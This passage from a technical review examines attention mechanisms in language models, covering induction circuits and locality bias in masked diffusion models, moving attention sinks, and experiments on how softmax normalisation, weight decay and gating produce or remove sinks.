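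To test induction, they generated 256 random tokens, repeated the sequence, and hid some of the tokens in one copy. A model can restore a hidden token only by finding the matching place in the other copy. The induction score is the gain in the log-probability of the correct token compared with a text that doesn't repeat. The next-token models read the same sequences without gaps and predicted the same tokens from the left. With two layers, the scores were:

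| Model | Available context | Induction score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | matching copy earlier in the text | 4.13 |
| Diffusion | matching copy later in the text | 4.07 |
| Next-token | matching copy earlier in the text | 3.46 |
| Diffusion | only the four left neighbours of the gap | 2.23 |
| Diffusion | four neighbours on each side of the gap | 4.39 |

A score of 4.13 nats means the repetition makes the correct token about 62 times as probable. In the last two rows, the restriction applies only to the eight tokens around the gap, and the matching copy stays fully visible. One-layer models of both kinds scored close to zero.

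The circuit behind these scores has two steps. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat □ on". In the first layer, a previous-token head copies "cat" into the gap's vector, and a next-token head copies "on" into it. The same two heads do this at every position, so the vector for the earlier "sat" also records that "cat" comes before it and "on" after it. In the second layer, induction heads compare these records. The gap's query matches the key of "sat", so the heads copy "sat" into the gap. Neither step depends on which copy comes first, which is why the scores are almost the same in both directions.

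An induction head in a next-token model needs only half of this preparation, because it predicts the next token from the position of the second "cat", where the visible word can supply the query. In a diffusion model, every gap starts as the same mask symbol, so the query has to come from information the first layer has collected from other positions.

Catruna and Radoi converted the models to make the heads' contributions easier to separate, then tested the circuit by replacing one head's output at a time with its average over texts without repetition. In the two-layer models, which scored 3.5 to 3.9 nats after the conversion, replacing the main previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and replacing the main next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. In each of these models, four second-layer heads put 0.25 to 0.56 of the gap's attention on the matching token, compared with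 about 0.03 for the next-highest head.

They also gave the models two conflicting passages. One matched only the token to the left of the gap and supported answer A, while the other matched only the token to the right and supported answer B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability. Replacing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and replacing the next-token head shifted it towards A, so either half of the circuit can determine the answer.

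The diffusion objective therefore produced both nearby attention, in first-layer heads that attend to adjacent tokens, and concentrated attention, in induction heads that attend mostly to a token 256 positions away. The next-token head can't exist under a causal mask, so this circuit needs two-sided attention. The experiment didn't include a model trained at a fixed masking rate, as BERT is, so it's unknown whether the varying rate matters.

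With only left context, the diffusion model reaches 2.23 nats, against 3.46 for the next-token model. This shows that its one-sided mechanism is no stronger, and Catruna and Radoi attribute its overall advantage to seeing both sides. The cause of the left-context deficit is less clear. The model may divide its induction heads between two directions, learn from fewer predictions, or both. Their masking schedule hides just over a third of the tokens on average, while a next-token model learns from nearly all of them.

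### A window of five tokens

Catruna and Radoi varied the length of the matching segment around the gap to find out how much surrounding context the circuit compares. The score was 0.03 nats with no matching neighbours. One matching neighbour on each side raised it to 2.28 and two raised it to 4.29, while longer segments added almost nothing. The effective window is therefore five tokens, including the gap. This limits which surrounding tokens the model compares, but the matching passage can be far away.

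Random tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 rarely repeat by chance, so one neighbour is usually enough to identify the right place. The second neighbour helps because it focuses more of the induction heads' attention on the matching token. In ordinary text, where words such as "the" recur often, a wider window might be more useful, and larger models may learn one.

The circuit works at almost any masking rate if the two nearest tokens on each side remain visible. The score rose slightly, from 4.31 to 4.71, as masking increased to 90% with those tokens visible, but fell to about 0.5 when the nearby tokens were hidden.

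The same models also collect information from the whole text. After the first attention layer, a linear predictor could estimate the share of masked tokens from the vector at a single position, explaining 82% to 91% of the variation. No position contains this information at the start, so attention must gather it from many places. A head with diffuse attention could do this by averaging over all tokens. However, Catruna and Radoi don't report the entropy of the heads responsible. When they inserted the signal for heavy masking while the models processed a lightly masked text, the models became less certain of their predictions, which shows that the models use this signal.

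### A preference for information near the gap

Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) found in *Masks Can Be Distracting* that large diffusion models use their context unevenly, although two-sided attention and a varied objective might be expected to prevent this. They tested LLaDA-8B, which learned by masked diffusion from random weights, and Dream-7B, which started from the weights of the next-token model Qwen2.5-7B. They compared these with Qwen2.5-7B itself and Llama-3-8B.

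Each prompt contained ten examples of one rule, such as choosing the adjective from "knit", "quirky" and "persuade", and 40 distracting examples of a different rule, such as choosing the largest number. The last question followed the same rule as the ten examples, and its answer was hidden. Piskorz and colleagues kept the ten examples together and changed only the block's position in the prompt.

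Both diffusion models were most accurate when the relevant block came immediately before the question, and their accuracy fell steadily as the block moved further away. Next-token models often do well at both ends of a text and worse in the middle. The diffusion models showed no similar advantage at the beginning, which fits the view that the causal mask favours early tokens.

This could still have been a preference for the end of the text, so Piskorz and colleagues also moved the question between the beginning, middle and end. Accuracy was highest when the relevant examples were near the question, wherever it was. They call this a locality bias. Dream also did better when the examples were to the left of the gap, as they would be for the next-token model it started from.

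Piskorz and colleagues also calculated how strongly small changes in each input token affect the answer. With the question at the end, this sensitivity was highest at both ends of the text in all models. It was more even in the diffusion models than in the next-token models. The diffusion models' accuracy nevertheless fell steadily with distance, so a model can evidently be sensitive to a token without using it successfully.

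The number of mask symbols also affects how well a diffusion model uses its context. When Piskorz and colleagues added masks after the answer, LLaDA's accuracy fell by up to 23 percentage points in the base version and 27 in the instruction-tuned version. Adding repeated full stops instead lowered accuracy by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. With many extra masks, accuracy depended less on the position of the relevant examples, mainly because it was poor at every position. A smaller locality bias can therefore mean that the model has become worse at using nearby information and no better at using distant information.

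### Does the loss weighting cause the bias?

Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the locality bias comes from the weighting in the masked diffusion loss. If p is the probability of hiding each token, the loss for a text includes a factor of 1/p:

loss = (1/p) × sum of −ln(probability of the correct token) over all hidden tokens

This gives more weight to each prediction in a lightly masked text. In such a text, the words near a masked word are usually visible and often enough to predict it, so the model might learn to rely on them.

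However, a lightly masked text also contains fewer predictions. With 1,000 tokens, p = 0.1 gives about 100 predictions with a weight of 10 each, and p = 0.9 gives about 900 with a weight of 1.11 each. The weights add up to about 1,000 in both cases, so the factor gives every masking rate the same total weight. It shifts training towards light masking only compared with an unweighted sum, in which the heavily masked text would count nine times as much.

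If masking rates vary evenly between 0 and 1, at least one of the two adjacent tokens is visible for 67% of the total weight with the factor, compared with 50% without it. The factor therefore makes nearby context available more often, but even the 50% without it could be enough to produce a locality bias in ordinary text, where nearby words tend to be the most informative.

Several results from Piskorz and colleagues also count against the weighting as the main cause:

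- Next-token models have no such factor but show a locality bias too. In a separate test with numerical data, their bias was stronger than that of the diffusion models.
- LLaDA-MoE-Base, another masked diffusion model, showed no significant preference for recent examples. Its accuracy was lower overall, and its developers had extended its training to texts of 8,000 tokens, so the prompts may have been too short to reveal a bias. Its sensitivity to individual tokens still favoured recent ones.
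- A short round of additional training reduced LLaDA's locality bias even though its prediction loss kept the factor of 1/p. This training also penalised the model for changing its answer when the number of extra masks changed, which may have outweighed any effect of the factor.

These results don't rule out a contribution from the weighting, and Piskorz and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear. A direct test would be to train the same model with different weightings and compare how its accuracy changes with distance. Catruna and Radoi's models can't provide this test, because averaging the loss over the hidden tokens also gives every masking rate equal total weight.

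### Moving sinks

In next-token models, the attention sink is usually the first token and stays there. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* shows that in diffusion models it can move while the model fills in a text. The study followed three models tuned to follow instructions, and tested what happens when queries can't attend to the sinks. For each head, it identified the strongest sinks at one denoising step and blocked attention to them at the next. The last three columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

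| Model | Starting weights | Typical sinks | No sinks blocked | One blocked | Ten blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | random | punctuation, white space and end markers, often moving right | 76% | 75% | 55% |
| Dream-7B | a next-token model | the rightmost gap, then moving left | 82% | 79% | 75% |
| MMaDA-8B | LLaDA-8B | few, mostly fixed | 54% | 53% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random (next-token training) | usually the first token | 85% | 2% | 1% |

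LLaDA's sinks often stay at one position for several steps and then disappear. In its deepest layers, masked tokens and tokens already filled in can have separate sinks. The study calls LLaDA's sinks semantic because they often fall on tokens that mark the structure of a text. It calls Dream's positional because they follow the boundary of the masked region, regardless of the words there. The contrast is partial, since mask tokens account for 37% of LLaDA's sinks and 32% of Dream's.

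The direction in which the sinks move may partly reflect how the models generate text. LLaDA fills blocks of tokens from left to right, and its sinks tend to move right as it does so. Dream can fill a gap at any position. The study suggests that Dream's positional sinks come from its initial weights, which were trained on next-token prediction, but comparing two models that also decode differently can't confirm this.

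MMaDA complicates any explanation of moving sinks based on the training objective. The model starts from LLaDA and is trained further on text and images. It still learns by masked diffusion and fills blocks from left to right, but its sinks mostly stay in place. Masked diffusion therefore does not always produce moving sinks, and later training can apparently remove most of them.

The study attributes the diffusion models' tolerance of blocked sinks to two-sided attention and to their ability to postpone uncertain predictions. The difference from Llama is large, but the researchers chose sinks from the attention of all queries in the diffusion models and only from that of the last token in Llama. The study's claim that blocking one sink lowers performance by less than 1% understates Dream's loss of 3 percentage points on GSM8K. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, blocking one sink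 caused no measurable loss in any of the three diffusion models.

The study's definition of a sink is also impossible to meet as written. It requires the average attention a token receives to exceed that of the other tokens by at least 3, but attention weights never exceed 1. The researchers must have used a different scale from the one they describe, so their count is difficult to reproduce.

### Attention floating

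Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar phenomenon, which they call attention floating, in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*. The tokens that receive the most attention are spread over several positions, which change between layers and denoising steps. In one example, the main position in the first layer moved from about 17 to 34 after step 14 and reached 46 after step 26. In the last layer, fewer positions stood out, and they differed from those in the first layer.

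Dai and colleagues also added up the average attention these tokens received in each layer. The total was lower in LLaDA and Dream than the attention Llama and Qwen gave to their first token alone. Diffusion models therefore had weaker sinks by this measure, as well as moving them. Weaker sinks need not mean higher attention entropy, since each query could still concentrate on a different token.

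Line breaks made up 61% of the floating tokens, end-of-text markers 29%, and LLaDA's mask symbol only 2%. In the sink study, the mask symbol's share was 37% for the same model. Dai and colleagues averaged attention over all heads before looking for prominent tokens, whereas the sink study examined each head separately. A mask symbol that only a few heads attend to would disappear in the average. The two studies also used different texts, so their figures don't necessarily conflict.

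From the changes across layers, Dai and colleagues infer a division of labour in which earlier layers use structural tokens to organise the text and deeper layers attend more to content. In support, they found that the heads most likely to attend to the relevant passage while generating an answer were mainly in the middle and deeper layers. They then argue that floating attention helps diffusion models use information in a prompt. Their evidence comes from five question-answering data sets, with and without retrieved documents:

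| Model | Average score without documents | With documents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 28.1 | 37.7 | 9.6 |
| Dream | 26.2 | 39.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA | 22.5 | 48.2 | 25.7 |

LLaDA accounts for most of the advantage. Dream gains only 3.6 points more than Qwen, and it starts from a lower score. Dai and colleagues didn't test whether changing the floating attention affects the answers, so differences in training or knowledge could also explain the gains.

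In another test, they placed the one document containing the answer at different positions among irrelevant documents. Position affected the diffusion models' accuracy less than it affected the next-token models'. This need not contradict the locality bias, because finding an answer in one document is a different task from working out a rule from ten examples. Piskorz and colleagues chose the harder task because simple retrieval is too easy to reveal the bias at these text lengths. LLaDA had already reached 100% in a standard retrieval test within its training length. A diffusion model may therefore find a single distant fact reliably and still have difficulty combining several distant examples.

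### What survives retraining by diffusion

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines what happens when developers turn a next-token model into a diffusion model. It compares Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B with their diffusion versions, Dream and DiffuLLaMA respectively. The models in each pair share the same basic architecture and starting weights.

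The comparison covered four tasks. Two can be solved from the preceding text alone: working out which of two people receives an object, and naming a year later than a given one. The other two depend on the whole sequence: combining given numbers to reach a target, as in 6 × (8 − 4) = 24, and filling a gap in the middle of a sentence. Kong and colleagues used only examples that both models in a pair solved.

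For each model and task, they used gradients to estimate how much every connection between components contributed to the answer, and kept the 1,000 strongest. These connections run between heads and feed-forward steps, not between token positions, so they aren't attention edges. The researchers then measured the overlap between the two sets, from which the approximate number of shared connections follows. They also calculated the average layer of the important components, weighted by contribution:

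| Task | Models | Shared connections | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Qwen, Dream | 320 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Recipient | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 160 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen, Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 100 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Target number | Qwen, Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Target number | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 60 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
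| Missing phrase | Qwen, Dream | 370 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

On the recipient task, both diffusion models kept part of the old circuit and still relied on middle and later layers. On the target-number task, they used almost entirely different connections, mostly in early layers. Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves old mechanisms when the preceding text is enough for the task and reorganises them when the task depends on the whole sequence.

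The depth figures fit this better than the shared connections do. Dream shares more connections with Qwen on the missing-phrase task than on the recipient task, even though the missing-phrase task requires context from both sides. Dream's average layer of 3.8 on the missing-phrase task is also doubtful, because a second analysis in the same paper, with slightly different numbers of denoising steps, gives about 10.6. With that figure, the shift towards early layers would be about 3 layers instead of 10.

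There is some evidence that the inherited parts matter. When Kong and colleagues removed the connections that both models shared on the recipient task, accuracy fell to 28.1%, compared with 92.4% when they removed the same number of other connections at random. However, connections that rank among the strongest in both models are likely to be more important than a random selection. The early layers also seem important. On the target-number task, removing important components from layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while the control removals left it at 89.4%.

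The analysis leaves out most of what retraining improved. Dream solved 48% of the target-number problems and Qwen 24%, but the analysis drew only on the 20% that both solved. The circuits therefore describe how Dream handles problems that Qwen could already do. The connections also don't show whether individual heads changed their attention, because a head could attend to different tokens while keeping its connection to a later component.

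Kong and colleagues point out that retraining changed the objective, the way the models generate text, the training data and the course of optimisation together. Dream tolerates extra masks better than LLaDA, has more positional sinks, and uses information to the left of a gap better than information to the right. All three differences could come from the Qwen weights Dream started with, but Dream and LLaDA also differ in training data and architecture. Comparing LLaDA with Llama-3-8B avoids inherited next-token weights, but these models differ in data and attention mask as well as objective. To isolate the effect of inheritance, researchers would need to train the same architecture by diffusion on the same data twice, once from random weights and once from a next-token model.

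## Does the training objective cause attention sinks?

Attention sinks appear under every objective described so far. They form on the first token in next-token models, on separators in BERT, and at shifting positions in diffusion models, so no single prediction task can be the whole cause. Controlled experiments suggest that sinks arise because softmax makes each query's attention weights sum to one and training produces many queries for which no token is useful. Changing either condition can remove most of the sink.

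### How a token absorbs attention at little cost

Suppose a head can attend to 64 tokens and currently has nothing useful to add. For simplicity, each value is a single number: 0 for the first token and 1 for the other 63. If all scores are equal, the head's output is 0.98, which disturbs the prediction. If the first token's score rises to 7 while the others stay at 0, that token receives 0.95 of the attention and the output falls to 0.05. The head is now almost switched off, although its weights still add up to one. It can switch back on if one of the other tokens gets a score of 10, because that token then receives 0.95 of the attention and the first token only 0.05.

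The score gradient favours this arrangement without any special incentive, because it raises the scores of tokens that are more useful than average. If the head's output makes the prediction worse, a token with a value of 0 is more useful than average because it does no harm. In the example, the first token's score initially rises 63 times as fast as each other token's score falls.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head of this kind in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the beginning of the text. Of the tokens they examined, that marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

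The small value explains why attending to a sink adds little to the output, but the token must also get a high score from almost every query. Gu and colleagues traced how this happens in Llama-3-8B. From about the second layer on, the first token's vector is far longer than the others because a few of its numbers are extremely large, a pattern known as massive activations. The normalisation before each attention step preserves these few numbers and shrinks the rest, so the first token's key points in an unusual direction. The key is short, but it makes a small angle with most queries. A score is the product of the query's length, the key's length and the cosine of the angle between them, so a short key can still produce a higher score than a long one. With a query of length 10, a key of length 2 at a cosine of 0.8 gives 16 before scaling, while a key of length 6 at a cosine of 0.1 gives 6.

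The causal mask makes the first token a convenient place for a sink. Every query can attend to it, and it can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. The token's meaning hardly matters, since 91% of the heads in Llama-3-8B still had a sink on the first token when Gu and colleagues replaced ordinary text with random tokens. When they repeated one token throughout, the rate fell to 0%. Llama encodes only the relative positions of tokens, so identical tokens get identical vectors and share the attention. GPT-2 XL, which adds a separate learned vector for each position, still had a sink rate of 62% on repeated tokens.

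### Controlled pre-training

To find out what in training produces sinks, Gu and colleagues trained many small models, changing one setting at a time. Their standard model followed the Llama 2 design, with ten layers of eight heads and about 60 million parameters, excluding token embeddings. They trained it for 20,000 steps of about a million tokens each, drawn from a 5-billion-token sample of the Pile, a large text collection. Its sink rate was 18.18%, or about 15 of the 80 heads, at the usual threshold of 0.3, and the sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

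Weight decay had a large effect:

| Weight decay | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.20% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (standard) | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.08% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.71% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.13% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Sinks formed even without weight decay, and moderate decay more than doubled their number. The rise to 41% came with a slightly worse loss, so more sinks did not mean a better model. At the highest decay settings, the model barely learned and the sinks disappeared.

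The paper treats weight decay as part of the loss function and writes it as an added penalty, γ‖θ‖². The models trained with AdamW, however, which applies the decay outside the loss. Leaving out minor corrections, each step is

θ ← θ − η (m / √v + γθ)

where θ is a weight, η the learning rate, m a running average of its gradient and v a running average of the squared gradient. If the penalty were part of the loss, its gradient would enter m and be divided by √v, so weights with large gradients would decay less. In AdamW, every weight shrinks by the same proportion. The table therefore shows an effect of the optimiser's regularisation, with the prediction task unchanged. The learning rate matters as well. Smaller rates delayed the sinks and left fewer of them, even when the models trained for longer.

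Two other experiments that Gu and colleagues list under the loss function also changed the attention mask. In prefix training, the model receives the first few tokens and predicts only the rest. Ordinary next-token training has a prefix of one, since the model never predicts the first token. With a prefix of five tokens, sinks still formed, but on various prefix tokens instead of always on the first. However, prefix training normally also lets the prefix tokens attend to one another in both directions, so the first token is no longer the only one that every token can attend to. Either this change or the change in the loss could explain why the sinks moved.

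In the other experiment, each query could attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens. The first token of the text was still a sink for queries near the beginning. For later queries, whose windows no longer included that token, the first token in the window did not become a sink instead. Sinks became rare when the window was small.

Altering the training data also changed the sink's strength or position. Replacing the first token of every training sequence with a random one raised the sink rate to 27.03%. When the first two tokens were random, the second token became the main sink, with a rate of 14.08% against 1.98% for the first. When the second or third token was the same in every sequence, the sink formed at that token. With the number of training steps fixed, models trained on much smaller samples had no sinks, and Gu and colleagues found that overfitting did not explain this.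 Position encoding made less difference, as sinks formed under all six schemes they tried, including no explicit encoding.

They also compared four released base models with their chat versions, which had received further training to follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 88.34% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.47% | 92.88% |
| Llama-2-13B | 91.69% | 90.94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.02% | 98.85% |

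The rates hardly changed, apart from a nine-point drop in Mistral, so Gu and colleagues looked for the origin of sinks in pre-training.

### Giving the model another outlet

If sinks exist to absorb spare attention, a model should prefer a better place to put it. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding an extra position to the model that every query could attend to:

| Addition | Sink rate, added position | Sink rate, first token | Validation loss |
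|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| A learned token before the text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| A learned key and value in each head | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| A learned key, with the value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| A learned value added to the output, no key | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The sink moved entirely from the first token to a key with a value of zero, which can't contribute any information. This key was a sink for about four times as many heads as the first token was in the standard model. It was evidently useful to many heads, but the almost identical losses suggest that they worked nearly as well without it.

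Changing the fixed value vector confirmed that it has to be small for the added position to take spare attention, because the position always injects that vector. In one series, Gu and colleagues gave the added position a value vector of length 5, and its sink rate fell to 44.43%. At length 20 the rate was 1.51%, and 25.88% of heads used the first token as a sink again.

With sigmoid attention, a head doesn't need a sink to produce a small output. Each score s becomes a weight 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), independently of the other scores. If all 64 tokens score −6, each gets a weight of about 0.0025, and the weights total only 0.16. Models with this type of attention had a sink rate of 0.44% and a validation loss of 3.70. When Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they added up to one, the sink rate was 30.24% and the loss 3.74. Both versions use the same function, data and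 objective, so the comparison isolates the effect of normalisation.

In models with a billion parameters, the sink rate was 45.11% for softmax attention and 2.46% for sigmoid attention without normalisation. The sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher (3.10 compared with 3.07). Unnormalised weights have no fixed total, so the researchers divided them by their sum to calculate the sink rate. The rate therefore measures how a head divides its attention, not how much it attends overall.

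### Changing which positions enter the loss

Rizwan and colleagues changed the objective instead and kept the softmax architecture. They trained eight-layer models with about one million parameters on their key-and-value retrieval task, at a length of 96 tokens. In one version, the loss covered the answer and, with a weight of 0.3, the next token at every other position. In the other, it covered only the answer. Both versions used the same data and the same three random starting points:

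| | Every position | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| First-token attention, average | 31.6% | 4.9% |
| First-token attention in each run | 45.5%, 8.9%, 40.5% | 5.1%, 4.6%, 5.0% |
| First-token attention, highest layer | 63.3% | 6.7% |
| Recall | 32.0% | 33.3% |

Uniform attention would give the first token about 4.4% of the attention at this length, so the models trained only on the answer had practically no sink. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of queries that have to produce an output. In their account, a loss at every position creates many queries that have no useful token to attend to but must still place their attention somewhere.

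The result fits the mechanism, but three features of the experiment weaken it as evidence. One is that the answer-only models trained on far fewer predictions. Both versions saw 24,000 sequences, which gave 24,000 predictions when only the answer counted towards the loss and about 2.3 million when every position did. Gu's small models also had no sinks early in training, so the answer-only models may have learned too little to form them.

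The measure also averages over queries that have little effect on the answer-only loss. In the last layer, only the query that produces the answer affects the loss. The other queries change during training only because they share weights with the answer query, and their nearly uniform attention may be left over from random initialisation. Reporting the answer query separately would show whether it has a sink.

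Finally, both versions did poorly at the task, with recall of 32% or 33%, only a little above the 25% that a model could reach without using the key. Their similar scores therefore can't establish that sinks are unnecessary for models that retrieve well.

The same paper reports a test that changed only the data. The filler was a repeated pattern of 24 symbols with some positions replaced at random. First-token attention was 9.5% with 15% of positions replaced and 43.8% with half replaced. This is consistent with the idea that unpredictable text gives heads nothing useful to attend to. However, each figure comes from a single run, and such runs differed widely in the main experiment.

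Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective produces the sink and the architecture does not. The sigmoid results contradict the second half of that claim, because there the objective stayed the same and the architecture removed the sink. Putting the two studies together gives:

| | Loss at every position | Loss at the answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | sinks | almost no sinks |
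| Sigmoid attention without normalisation | almost no sinks | untested |

Rizwan and colleagues' explanation depends on the architecture, because a head has to place its attention somewhere only if its weights must add up to one. Sinks also do not require a loss at every position, since BERT has them on separator tokens although it predicts only about 15% of its tokens.

### Letting a head switch itself off

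A gate offers another way to remove sinks while keeping softmax. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1:

gated output = y ⊙ σ(xW)

Here y is the head's output, x is the vector at the query's position, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each number in y by its own gate. In the earlier example, a gate of 0.05 would reduce the unwanted output of 0.98 to 0.05, as the sink did, without moving any attention.

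They trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token, on 400 billion tokens. The objective was the same throughout, and only the gate differed:

| Gate | Average gate value | First-token attention | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One per head and dimension | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
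| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors, before averaging | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to 0.5 or more | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

In the most affected layer, first-token attention fell from 83% to 4%. The sink nearly disappears only when each head can close its own gate for a particular query. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token being attended to, so it can't close for one query and stay open for another. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't switch the head off, and the sink stays almost as strong as before. The shared gate and the value gate each reduce first-token attention by about a third in Qiu and colleagues' figures, although their text says that neither reduces it.

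The restricted gate left the sink in place but still achieved almost half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity, so a gate has benefits besides removing the sink. Qiu and colleagues attribute the restricted gate's improvement to the non-linear step that a gate inserts between two linear ones, which lets the head compute a wider range of functions.

A strong attention sink can exist without massive activations. The value gate reduced the average largest activation from 1,053 to 125, close to the 94 achieved by the best gate, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention.

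### Why the gate failed in a small model

When Rizwan and colleagues added the same kind of gate to their one-million-parameter model, first-token attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%, a drop far smaller than the standard deviation between runs (17 to 20 percentage points). They point to the gate's average value of 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, which means that the gate was mostly open and a sink was still useful to the heads. The restricted gate in the larger model supports this explanation, because it had a similar average value of 0.653 and hardly affected the sink.

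The gate can work in models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained matched pairs of models with and without the gate, based on the design of Pythia, a family of openly released language models. With 410 million parameters and 15 billion tokens of training, first-token attention was 8.4% without the gate and 1.3% with it. Uniform attention over the 512 tokens they tested would also give 1.3%. In models with 2.8 billion parameters, the gate reduced first-token attention from 14.7% to 1.1%. These models differ from the one in the small experiment in both size and training length, so the results don't show which of the two kept the small model's gate open.

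Kim and colleagues also tested whether the sink in their models depends on a token's position or its type. In the ungated 410-million-parameter model, an end-of-text marker inserted three quarters of the way through a text became the strongest sink in 95% of cases. Sinks on separators can therefore form without BERT's masked-token training.

### What the gate does to a sink

Most of the same paper is a mathematical analysis of the gate. It starts from the outputs Y = AV, where A holds the attention weights and V the value vectors. The matrix YYᵀ/d records how similar the outputs at different positions are, with d as the length of each output. If all value vectors are unrelated and equally long on average, its expected value is proportional to

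Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ

where cⱼ is column j of A, the list of weights that token j receives from all queries. A sink has one large column, so it makes many outputs vary together in a single direction. Kim and colleagues call this a spectral spike.

If there are four tokens and each one after the first gives 0.9 of its attention to the first and 0.1 to itself, the first column of the attention matrix is (1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Its squared length is 3.43, and that of each other column is 0.01, so the sink accounts for 99% of the total. This assumes the sink's value vector is as long as the others, but real sinks tend to have short ones. If it is a tenth as long, the sink's contribution falls to 0.034 and its share to about 53%.

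The measurements support this correction. In a one-billion-parameter Qwen model without a gate, the overlap between the outputs' main direction and the columns of the strongest sinks was 0.97 assuming equal values, but 0.64 with the model's real value vectors. The overlap for a random direction was only 0.003, so sinks do shape the outputs, but less than we would predict from their attention weights.

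Kim and colleagues prove that a gate shrinks any such spike, which follows because no gate value exceeds 1. Whether it shrinks sinks more than other patterns is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the measure. In the gated Qwen model, directions closely aligned with sinks kept 4.7% of their energy, and weakly aligned ones kept 4.4%. The closely aligned directions lost more only after every output dimension was rescaled to the same variance, when they kept 74% and the others kept 95%.

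The gate also weakens the training signal that reaches a sink's value vector. Without a gate, the gradient for the first token's value is

Σₜ aₜ₁ δₜ

where aₜ₁ is the weight from query t to the first token and δₜ is the gradient at that query's output. A sink collects gradients from nearly every query. The gate multiplies each δₜ by its own values before the sum. In the 410-million-parameter models, the gradient at the first token's value was 25.4 times as large as at an average token without the gate and 5.7 times with it. Kim and colleagues link this to an argument that Chen and Yao made in 2026, according to which concentrated gradients help cause massive activations. The largest activations in these models fell from 320 to 67 on average.

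This gradient result holds the attention weights fixed, so it doesn't explain why the trained model attends less to the first token. The score gradient suggests a reason. With gating, the usefulness of token j becomes −(G ⊙ δ) · vⱼ, where G is the vector of gate values. If every gate value is 0.05, the differences in usefulness between tokens shrink to a twentieth of their size, and the pressure to move attention to a harmless token shrinks with them. Kim and colleagues describe their gradient analysis as a local account, not a theory of the whole training process.

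### Are sinks useful?

The experiments with added keys suggest that a sink absorbs attention that a head doesn't need. Barbero and colleagues propose a broader function, arguing that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts because they slow the mixing between tokens that can lead to rank collapse.

If a query divides its attention evenly over ten tokens, a change of 1 in one token's value changes the output by 0.1. If a sink takes 0.9 and the other nine tokens share the rest evenly, the same change to one of those nine changes the output by only 0.011. Barbero and colleagues extend this to a whole model by adding up the products of attention weights along every path from one token to another, which gives an upper bound on how strongly the first can influence the second. The bound leaves out changes to the attention weights themselves, and a low bound alone doesn't show that the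 model needed to limit that influence.

They tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect on the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they removed the marker at the beginning of the text. But removing the marker can damage a model in other ways. They also trained their own models, with about 120 million parameters, on text that always began with a marker, and leaving it out later raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma relies on its marker in a similar way, this damage could explain some of the wider spread.

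Two trends also fit the account. In models that each trained on 5 billion tokens, there were almost no sinks at a context length of 128 tokens and many more at longer lengths. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention rose with size:

| Model | Layers | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 46.0% |
| 70B | 80 | 73.5% |
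| 405B | 126 | 78.3% |

The idea of spare attention also predicts the first trend, because a longer text contains more tokens that are irrelevant to a given query. The second trend is less general. Of the five model families that Gu and colleagues examined, only Pythia clearly had more sinks in its larger models.

The two accounts are compatible, because a head that switches off also stops mixing. The claim that sinks are necessary is harder to defend. In another set of runs, Barbero and colleagues varied how the marker was used and whether tokens could attend to earlier documents in the same training sequence. Sink rates ranged from 28% to 91%, but validation losses ranged only from 2.67 to 2.70, provided that models that had learned to rely on the marker were tested with it.

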